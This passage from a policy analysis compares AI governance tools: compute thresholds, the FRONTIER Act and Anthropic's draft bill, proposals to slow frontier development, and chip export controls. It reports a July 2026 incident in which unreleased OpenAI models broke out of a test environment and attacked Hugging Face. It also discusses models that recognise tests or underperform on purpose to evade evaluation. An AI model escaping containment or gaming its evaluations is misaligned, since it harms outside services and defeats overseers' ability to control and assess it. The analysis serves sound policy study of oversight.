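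The best answer to Sacks on start-ups is a second condition based on company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the policy framework that Anthropic published in June and then turned into the draft. Under that framework, the rules would cover a company only if it trained a very large model and also had annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the final bill keeps this condition, a start-up could train a model well above 10^25 and have no duties until it became a very large business.

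A threshold set at a fixed number of operations or dollars covers more companies as the industry grows, so the concern about what it will "eventually" cover is harder to answer. In the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the policy researcher Charlie Bullock describes the draft's rulemaking powers as "almost nonexistent". If he is right, officials might have little power to raise the threshold later.

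Anthropic's reply to critics of its draft bill, which Mowshowitz reproduces in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, did not discuss compute. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered four other criticisms, and the "risk thresholds" he offered to reconsider are amounts of death and damage. Much of the pressure on Anthropic came from the opposite side to Sacks's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

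Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which predates the bill, defends thresholds more generally, calling them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Without a threshold, a legislature determined to regulate might put duties on every developer. This is a good argument for having a compute threshold, but it gives no reason to choose 10^25 over 10^26.

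### An official or a formula

A regulator with the power to move a threshold can also abuse that power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz recounts one such objection to the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, soon after Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced it. The critic accepted that the bill would not kill open-weight AI, but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds.

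Heim and Koessler describe an alternative, a threshold that adjusts automatically. For example, a law could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would limit officials' discretion but give the largest developer some control over the threshold. A company that trained a model with ten times the previous record compute would raise the threshold tenfold, which could free its rivals from their duties even though their models were no safer. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, and many developers keep the size of their runs secret. Heim and Koessler would let regulators correct any such formula as knowledge improves.

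Regulators could also tie the threshold to a fixed capability by measuring "effective compute", the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations in three years' time would still count as 10^26, so nobody would have to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use, and a company could make its model do badly on whichever one the regulator chose. Nobody can reliably calculate effective compute before training, when a developer needs to know whether the law will apply.

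### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should cover large AI developers as companies rather than individual models. Coverage could depend on a company's annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that risk depends on much of what a company does, including how it guards its secrets and uses its systems internally, and that a single model's training compute is a poor guide to these activities.

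If a law set its threshold by research spending, a company above the threshold would have the same duties whether its next model took 10^25 operations or 10^28. Nobody would have to adjust the rule for algorithmic efficiency, and a company couldn't escape it by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning or inference. A spending test also covers a company with rich investors and no sales, which can avoid some of California's duties because they depend on revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover such a company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

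This approach suits anyone who thinks the danger lies in new capabilities, whether they fear misuse or misalignment, because the companies that spend the most will usually discover those capabilities first. It is much less useful to someone who fears a fixed capability. In the worked example, the chips for a dangerous model cost about $2.6 million after three years, and a company that spent only that much would be far below the limit. A defender of company-based regulation can reply that a compute threshold low enough to cover such a company would also cover too many others for officials to supervise. They can add that by then governments would do better to spend their money on vaccines and secure software.

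## What should crossing a threshold trigger?

The harm a badly placed threshold does depends on what companies must do when they cross it. A threshold that catches hundreds of harmless models is a nuisance if companies only have to notify the government, but it could ruin them and deprive everyone else of useful models if they have to stop training. Testing, outside audits, required safeguards and licensing fall between these two extremes. People who fear misuse and people who fear misalignment can benefit from each of these intermediate measures, though often from different versions.

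### From a notice to a halt

The lightest consequence is notification, which means the developer tells a regulator that it is training, or has trained, a model above the threshold. These notices give people worried about misuse a list of companies whose models criminals might want to use or steal. They also give people worried about misalignment a list of places where a system might be hard to control, which is most useful if developers must give notice before training starts.

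Testing shows what a model can do. To assess the risk of misuse, officials want to know whether the model can help a novice make a weapon and how easily a user can get around its refusals. To assess the risk of misalignment, they want to know whether it could break out of its developer's network, and what it does when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. A US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

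An outside audit examines the company as well as the model. Auditors can check whether staff investigate suspicious customers, which matters for misuse. They can also check whether anyone reads the logs of what AI systems do on the company's own computers, which matters for misalignment. Without an audit, officials have to rely on what the company tells them about both.

Some safeguards work against both human misuse and misaligned AI systems. A frontier model's weights make a very large file, so limiting how much data can leave the building hinders both a thief and an escaping system. Other safeguards help with only one danger. Checking customers' identities does nothing about a misaligned system inside the company, and requiring staff to approve that system's actions does little to stop a terrorist with a subscription. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Politico's *House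 AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would make top AI companies build the means to shut down or slow their models. Such a switch could cut off a criminal customer or stop a misbehaving system, but it wouldn't work on a stolen copy.

A licensing rule requires a company to get permission before it acts. People who fear dangerous customers can be satisfied if releasing a model requires a licence, but people who fear misalignment want training or internal use to require one. Either requirement gives the government a great deal of power over the company, which is a drawback for anyone who fears misuse by governments.

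The most severe consequences are a halt, which stops a particular model after officials have found a danger, and a cap, which stops every model above a certain size without requiring such a finding. MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs is a cap. Halting sales protects people from misuse by the model's customers but leaves the model running inside the company, so people who fear misalignment want a halt to cover internal use and further training too. A halt cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

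### What compute should decide

Severe consequences require good evidence of danger, and training compute is poor evidence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) therefore argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that crossing a compute threshold should trigger scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security, but should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. They would base that decision mainly on capability thresholds, which can trigger further safeguards or a quick pause.

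Koessler and colleagues also discuss risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Such a limit would be the best basis for decisions about AI if anyone could estimate the risk reliably. Since nobody can, they want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mostly on the capability thresholds.

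Suppose a government will accept no more than a one-in-10,000 increase in the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. Analysts trace the steps from a model's advice to a finished weapon and estimate how much help would push the increase past that limit. Officials set the capability threshold at that level of help, perhaps after also weighing the model's benefits. A model with no dangerous ability can go on sale even if it was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

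This works well for misuse, where a test can come close to what a criminal would do with the model. It works less well if a model may hide its abilities. Training compute is one of the few facts a model can't disguise in a test, so people who worry about hidden abilities have a reason to let compute decide more, at least until tests improve. Regulators could set capability thresholds well below the dangerous level to leave a margin for error, but that wouldn't protect against a model that hides an ability completely.

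### When the danger begins

Outsiders can't misuse a model before its release unless they steal it, but loss of control can begin as soon as the developer runs the model on its own computers.

In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew where the attack had come from. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less elaborate incidents.

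No customer had access to the models and no one had stolen them, so duties that began at release would have come too late. Hugging Face also had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

The incident is weaker evidence that the models had goals of their own. They got past one barrier after another, which looks like steering towards an outcome, but OpenAI may have set that outcome in the evaluation. Someone who regards AI as a tool can call the incident an industrial accident, in which a company tested a dangerous machine with the guard off. Even on that view, the machine did damage before the company released it. Loss of control doesn't require an unintended aim, so even people who deny that AI systems have goals now have a good reason to want some duties to start before release.

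Beliefs about goals affect how much early oversight people will want. If the trouble came from a badly built test environment and missing safeguards, OpenAI can fix the environment and turn on the safeguards, and an inspector can check both in an afternoon. But if the models will look for another way out whenever someone closes the last one, outsiders need to watch throughout training rather than inspect once.

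Early duties have a smaller benefit for someone who worries only about misuse. A model that can hack other companies is worth stealing even before its release, so its developer should improve security as soon as that ability appears. Occasional testing during training may be enough to detect it.

### What a test can find

A tester checking for misuse acts like a determined criminal, rephrasing a request a hundred times or retraining the model to stop it refusing. If the model ever gives useful help with a weapon, the tester knows the model can be misused. A tester checking for misalignment looks at what the system tends to do when nobody is steering it towards harm, and can easily miss a rare tendency.

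Suppose a system does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of catching it. A company that gives the system a million tasks a day can expect about 100 such events daily. The test is even less useful if the system can tell that it is a test and then behaves well:

rate seen in tests = true rate × (1 − share of tests the system recognises)

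If the system recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves well in them, the rate of the behaviour in testing falls to one in 100,000, and the chance of catching it in 1,000 tasks falls to about 1 per cent. If the system recognises every test, more testing of the same kind will not catch the behaviour.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group whose staff wrote *AI 2027*, proposes ways to catch models that do badly on tests on purpose. The paper is mainly concerned with companies that might train their models to fail in order to avoid tighter limits. An auditor can give the model extra training on the tested tasks, because a model that already has the ability should improve quickly. Automated auditors could also search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to fail. People who regard AI as a tool have good reason to support these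 checks, since they would see the company as the dishonest party.

Extra training helps uncover a system's hidden abilities but not its hidden tendencies. If an auditor rewards a system for behaving well in tests, it will do so, but the auditor will learn little about how it behaves in the rest of its work. People who fear misalignment therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, including incident reports.

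The state laws leave out many near misses because they count theft and loss of control only if somebody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would cover more of them. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report three of the bill's four kinds of incident even if no harm resulted: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer to get around its controls.

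### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

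The bill uses compute much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Heavier duties depend on money as well:

| Developer, over the previous three years | Added duties |
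|---|---|
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, reports on risks from internal use |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

The verifiers would hold the licences, so developers wouldn't need permission to train or release a model. A verifier would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the benefits of its models outweighed the remaining risk. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a halt. An official at the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which does little to address concerns about a particular ability that takes less compute to train each year.

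The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order can take effect before that finding is complete, without warning if there is no time for one, and lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order through distillation.

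A company under a provisional order can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order. But the hearing takes place within the Commerce Department, and no court can intervene until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's leaked draft requires the same amount of threatened harm but leaves the decision to a judge. The harm has to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other federal agency or official could do so. The FRONTIER Act also bars federal officials from halting a model over imminent catastrophic risk by any other route.

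David Sacks thought the draft would cover too many companies, while safety advocates thought it would do too little to the companies it covered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

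The evaluators would have to register with the government but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete for business by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. That would be bad for both groups, because a lenient auditor could miss poor checks on customers as easily as it could miss a system that deceives its developer.

Calvin also thinks the draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. In comments reproduced on thezvi, he concludes that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Eight states are already suing OpenAI for an order that would stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

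Some critics praised parts of the draft. Hashim prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and liked its rules on auditors' access to information, although he considered it weaker overall. He also gave the best argument for the weaker powers, which is that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export restrictions stopped access to two of its models from June 12 until July 1, 2026.

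Anthony Cimino of Anthropic replied that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency and that the bar should not be so high that nobody uses the power. He offered to reconsider the amounts of harm, which he said came from Californian law. In his full response, reproduced on thezvi, he promised clearer wording so that states keep a role in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He also promised proposals to stop companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator. He wrote that, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic had already changed the draft to let a court halt internal use and to require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

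Zvi Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he wants the government to halt a dangerous model first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. He also observed that the Hugging Face attack did far less than $1 billion in damage. Officials might still have been able to halt the models, because both bills cover threatened harm as well as harm already done. But they would have had to show that a much worse attack was imminent, and people who fear misalignment want to act on much earlier warnings.

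The bills differ very little over whether AI systems have goals, since both cover weapons and models that evade control, and both allow a halt to internal use. They differ more over how far to trust the government. Anyone who fears that officials will misuse the power to halt models has a reason to want a judge involved, whatever their views on AI. Involving a judge causes delay, and the harm from delay depends on the danger. If a closed model turns out to help poisoners, its developer can still cut off all of its customers a week later, although some may already have what they wanted. If a system is copying itself to other companies' computers, or a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, a week may be too long. A law could let the Secretary halt a model at once and require a judge to confirm the order within days, but neither bill does this.

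### Slowing the frontier

A halt applies to a single model, while pacing deliberately slows AI development across the field above a stated capability. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories believe that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should have the option of slowing it.

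IFP finds some evidence for the first belief and considers the other two plausible but hard to measure. The dangers it lists would concern people with many different views. Faster research could give attackers new abilities before defenders are ready, produce systems faster than companies learn to control them, and put one company far ahead of everyone else. IFP would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company reached one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into serving customers, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive could accept such a rule, because it would impose little burden if the threshold is never reached.

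The AI Futures Project published four more specific options in August 2026. It recommends aggressive pacing from roughly the point at which AI can do all of a company's software engineering, though some of its staff would start immediately. Under this recommendation, a capability would trigger the rule and compute would be one of the things the rule limits, which is consistent with the view that compute alone shouldn't decide what may go ahead. The group mainly worries that AI will permanently escape human control, but it mentions in a footnote that pacing would also allow time to build safeguards against people who would use AI to cause a catastrophe.

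The risk of model theft gives people who fear misuse another reason to consider all four options. The AI Futures Project argues that US companies can't yet keep a determined foreign government out of their computers. If so, a company that races ahead may end up giving dangerous abilities to whoever steals its models, and slower progress would give its security staff time to catch up.

One option is to require companies to use all of their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training new ones. Companies would keep their income, and inspectors would have a simple rule to check. The rule would have some gaps, since a company could prepare training data beforehand and its staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

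A pause in training has limited appeal for someone who fears only misuse. Criminals could still buy access to existing models, and access might become easier to get because every chip would be serving customers. Companies would also have no computing power to train better safeguards. A short pause could still be worthwhile if the next models would help attackers more than defenders and the defenders had a plan for using the time. For example, it would help hospitals that need six months to repair known software flaws.

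The AI Futures Project would have companies use 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety work, leaving 5 per cent for making AI more capable. It wants the safety work published because a regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that improves capability. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. The group would start the safety share at about 5 per cent and raise it after working out how much companies should be allowed to keep secret.

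*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to think about how much this would slow progress. It models the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In the model, if the computing power spent on research and training grows half as fast, so does the length of those tasks. Suppose a company spends half of its computing power on research and training, and its total grows fivefold a year. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would help capability as much as another 5 per cent, so the rule would leave the equivalent of 10 per cent, or a fifth of the previous amount. The model implies that progress would fall about a year behind and then return to its old speed, because the company's total would still be growing. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research without needing more chips, which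 is what the signatories of the letter fear most.

Someone who fears misuse would see some value in a year's delay and in safety research on spotting criminal customers or making models refuse dangerous requests. The duty to publish is a problem because a paper on how users get around a safeguard also shows others how to do it. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold details. If auditors granted it generously for work on weapons and hacking, someone who fears only misuse could reasonably accept this option.

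**Companies couldn't use a new model for AI research until nine months after its training ended.** They could still train and sell new models during that time. The rule mainly addresses misalignment, since a system that helps build its successor could sabotage the work or give the successor its own aims. The rule would delay the first opportunity for a system capable of this to do it. The AI Futures Project offers the rule as an alternative to the 70 and 25 per cent minimums, not in addition to them.

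The rule would do little to stop a terrorist, who could buy access to the newest model on the day of its release. But the public would usually get a new model before the company could use it to build the next one. People who fear misuse by AI companies themselves have a strong reason to want this, because no company could secretly use its best model to pull far ahead of everyone else. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research could accept the rule too, since they would expect it to slow companies very little.

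**A ceiling on assessed risk.** Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, and concedes that this is enormously higher than aviation regulators allow. The figure comes from an example in which careful regulation reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. Three companies that each ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 per cent. If a slowdown stretched those 18 months to three years and the monthly risk didn't fall, the total would be about 66 per cent, so a monthly ceiling has to come down if the slowdown lasts.

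Whether this option protects against misuse depends on which risks the assessors count. A ceiling on existential risk alone could permit a model that helps someone kill thousands of people. The AI Futures Project would prefer several ceilings, for harms ranging from catastrophe to extinction. With those ceilings, someone who fears only misuse would have more reason to support this option than any other. It would reward a company for checking its customers better as well as for controlling its systems better, and would let a company go faster if it could show that its work was safe.

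It would also be the easiest of the four to abuse. An assessor's estimate is a judgement, and an official who wanted to punish a company could pressure the assessors to make a harsh one. A rule about shares of computing power would apply equally to every frontier company, and a breach would be easier to prove. People who fear misuse by the government may therefore prefer that cruder rule.

All four options would bind only American companies unless other countries joined. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. China's progress would slow too, because some of it depends on copying American models and methods. An American slowdown could therefore last about a year before the leading systems came from developers not bound by it.

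## Do export controls on chips serve both aims?

Export controls on chips might let American companies go slowly for longer before Chinese companies catch up, so people who fear misaligned AI have a reason to support the controls. The US government introduced them in 2022 for a different reason, to deprive China's military and security services of computing power. Selling China fewer chips serves that purpose directly, but it makes an accident with a misaligned system less likely only if somebody uses the extra time to be more careful.

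### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and who may receive them. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's top speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 5,000. The newer H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 16,000. Because TPP depends only on the chip, officials can apply a limit at the point of sale, before anyone uses the chip.

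The 2022 rules also considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a manufacturer could avoid them by slowing those connections without slowing the chip's arithmetic. In October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the bureau replaced connection speed with performance density, which is roughly a chip's processing performance divided by its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries.

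The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required officials to review most applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial". It tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the bureau's list of restricted buyers, and extended those restrictions to more goods made outside the United States. The rule also covered chipmaking machines and the help that American companies and individuals give to Chinese chip factories.

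The bureau's reasons were mainly military. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to run autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its own citizens. It noted that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so sellers struggle to tell where a product will end up.

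All of these reasons concern who holds the chips. An American company can buy the same chips without an export licence and use them in the United States to train a system it can't control.

### Fewer chips for hostile states

Someone who regards AI as a tool can defend the controls without a theory of AI systems' goals. If a government would use chips to design missiles or track dissidents, other people are safer when it has fewer chips. The controls also put some limit on what a government can do with a model it steals or downloads, because running the model still requires hardware.

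How much protection export controls give depends on how much computing each use needs. Monitoring millions of people through cameras and phone records takes a lot of computing every day, so a shortage of chips limits it. Designing one weapon may take far less, and an army could claim whatever chips the country has before anyone else. Chinese hospitals and start-ups might then feel the shortage before missile designers did. Controls would limit the army more if it depends on civilian companies to train its best models, since those companies need many chips.

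Terrorists and criminals don't buy chips by the thousand, so the controls affect them only indirectly. Some of the strongest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, come from Chinese companies. If a chip shortage delays those models, criminals get them later and defenders have longer to prepare. The controls don't help someone whose main fear is misuse by the American government or American companies.

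### A lead that somebody has to spend

A misaligned system is dangerous whoever builds it, so people who fear misalignment need a different argument for export controls. They can argue that fewer developers at the frontier means fewer chances of an accident. If each developer runs an independent 1 per cent risk every month of permanently losing control of a system, the combined risk over a year is about 45 per cent with five developers and about 30 per cent with three.

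That gain is easy to lose, because the total would return to about 46 per cent if the three remaining developers became less careful and each ran a risk of 1.7 per cent a month. Export controls also mostly delay Chinese developers rather than remove them, so an accident that would have happened in China this year might happen there next year.

The better argument is that export controls could lengthen the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about 4 to 8 months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability, and says the United States could use its lead to slow down without falling behind. The group doesn't propose export controls as a way to lengthen the lead, but if a shortage of chips added six months, American developers could spend that time testing their systems before building more powerful ones.

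This also assumes that they would use the time to go slower. The government's stated aim gives little reason to expect that. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), the bureau told a public briefing that the new approach was meant to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had used a month earlier. A country that slows down for eight months to work on safety shortens its lead by eight months. An official who fears China's army therefore wants to keep the lead that someone who fears misalignment wants to use for safety work.

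Competition inside the United States is another reason to doubt the premise. A company that is eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of the nearest American one, and it would lose its place if it slowed down alone. The export rules don't slow all the leading American companies together, so the lead over China allows caution only if another measure does, such as the domestic pacing proposals.

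A supporter of the controls can reply that a lead is worth having even before it is used. If clear evidence of danger appears next year, a government may be more willing to stop its companies if they are well ahead of their rivals than if they are level with them. This is a good reply, but it means the controls help only if officials recognise the evidence and act on it.

The lead also depends on more than chips, because Chinese developers can distil or steal American models. A company that stole a finished model would need chips to run it, but it would have skipped the training run that the chip shortage was supposed to delay. Spending on guarding models might therefore protect the lead better than a tighter limit on chips.

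### Could the controls make misalignment more dangerous?

Fear of misalignment can also be a reason to oppose export controls. Chinese leaders may conclude from the controls that the United States is trying to win a contest, and refuse to delay a powerful system for the sake of safety. American companies can then cite China's haste to justify their own. Supporters can answer that the controls didn't start the race. The bureau's 2022 rule mentions that China had already announced its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the controls could still intensify the race.

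The controls might also speed up Chinese chip-making. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia may buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, and that money helps pay for better Chinese designs. Gomes expects restrictions on open-weight models to push people to alternatives in the same way.

This would hurt every kind of compute governance, because governments can control chips only while a few companies supply them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If China could make all the advanced chips it wanted before then, it could leave the controls out.

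Supporters reply that China was already developing its own advanced chips in 2022, and that restrictions on chip-making machines slow this effort more than extra customers help it. If they are right, the restrictions on machines matter more in the long run than those on chips. Someone who agrees could favour selling China more chips and fewer machines.

The most serious cost could be to an international agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks that an agreement that included China could buy years of slower development, and possibly decades. Let *g* be the months of slower development that the controls make possible. Let *Y* be the months that an agreement would buy, and *q* the amount by which the controls reduce the chance of reaching one. If slowing down were all that mattered, the controls would be worth having when:

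*g* > *q* × *Y*

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the controls add six months to the lead, that American developers use all six to go slower, and that an agreement would gain ten years, or 120 months. The controls then do more harm than good if they reduce the chance of an agreement by more than five percentage points. If the developers use none of the lead to go slower, any reduction does more harm than good. Someone who fears China's military can ignore this calculation, because the benefit they want doesn't depend on anybody slowing down.

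But *q* could also be negative, because governments have more reason to sign an agreement if the United States offers them access to chips in return. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Belfield, who co-wrote *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, has described the controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and can get help with nuclear power. A similar bargain could give countries chips if they accepted limits on dangerous training runs. The United States could offer that bargain only if it were willing to relax its controls, which an official who wanted the largest possible lead would resist.

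An agreement would also be easier to monitor if there were fewer chips to count. The AI Futures Project warns about "dark compute", meaning computing power that an agreement doesn't cover and nobody monitors, and wants governments to start limiting it now. Export controls reduce the number of chips that reach China, but they also give people a reason to hide the ones that do, and the owner of a smuggled chip is unlikely to declare it to an inspector.

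### What the controls have achieved

According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about five times as much AI supercomputing performance as China. We would expect such a gap if the controls worked, but it doesn't measure their effect, because American companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway. A comparison by country also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

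Chinese companies commonly began renting advanced chips abroad. They couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as sales to China became harder. For several years, then, the controls restricted where Chinese companies could use advanced chips more than whether they could use them.

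Smuggling adds to the supply. If the $160 million worth of chips in the case Gomes mentions cost about $30,000 each, that network moved about 5,300 of them. At the speed Meta achieved, they could train Llama 3 405B in about seven months. One smuggling network could therefore supply a serious developer, though with far fewer chips than frontier clusters have. Cases like this include only the smuggling that investigators found, so the total could be much larger.

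People who argue that the controls have failed most often cite the success of Chinese developers. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of its estimated training compute, and the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. A shortage of chips did not keep Chinese companies far from the frontier. But a company short of chips has a strong incentive to learn to train efficiently, so a capable model trained with little compute is compatible with a real shortage. The shortage may limit how many experiments a company can run, or how many customers it can serve, more than how good its best model is.

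Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and the rules have changed too often to isolate the effect of any one version. In January 2025, for example, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and controlled exports of the weights of advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule just before most companies had to start complying in May.

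### H200 sales

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. Officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for chips that exceed either limit still face a presumption of denial.

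For each chip model, a seller can ship to China at most half as many chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of that model. The seller must also certify that the sale won't delay American orders and isn't for a prohibited military use, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

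The laboratory checks only the chips' performance, and the conditions the bureau describes don't cover how the buyer will test or control the AI systems it trains. An official worried about misalignment could, for example, approve a licence only if the buyer let outsiders examine any frontier model trained on the chips. That condition would do little to address fears about China's army, because a weapon that works as intended could pass a test for loss of control.

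The official who fears the army also has reason to doubt the condition on military use. The new policy depends on sellers telling civilian from military purposes in China, and in 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that they often couldn't. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the sales, arguing that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). If Chinese companies keep building on American chips, Huawei has fewer customers and the United States keeps something to bargain with. Someone who fears misalignment could support the sales for that reason, or oppose them because they shorten the lead.

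The sales have since stopped, at least for now. In December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that Nvidia had told investors it was no longer selling licensed H200s to China and that they should expect no revenue from the country.

### Rented chips

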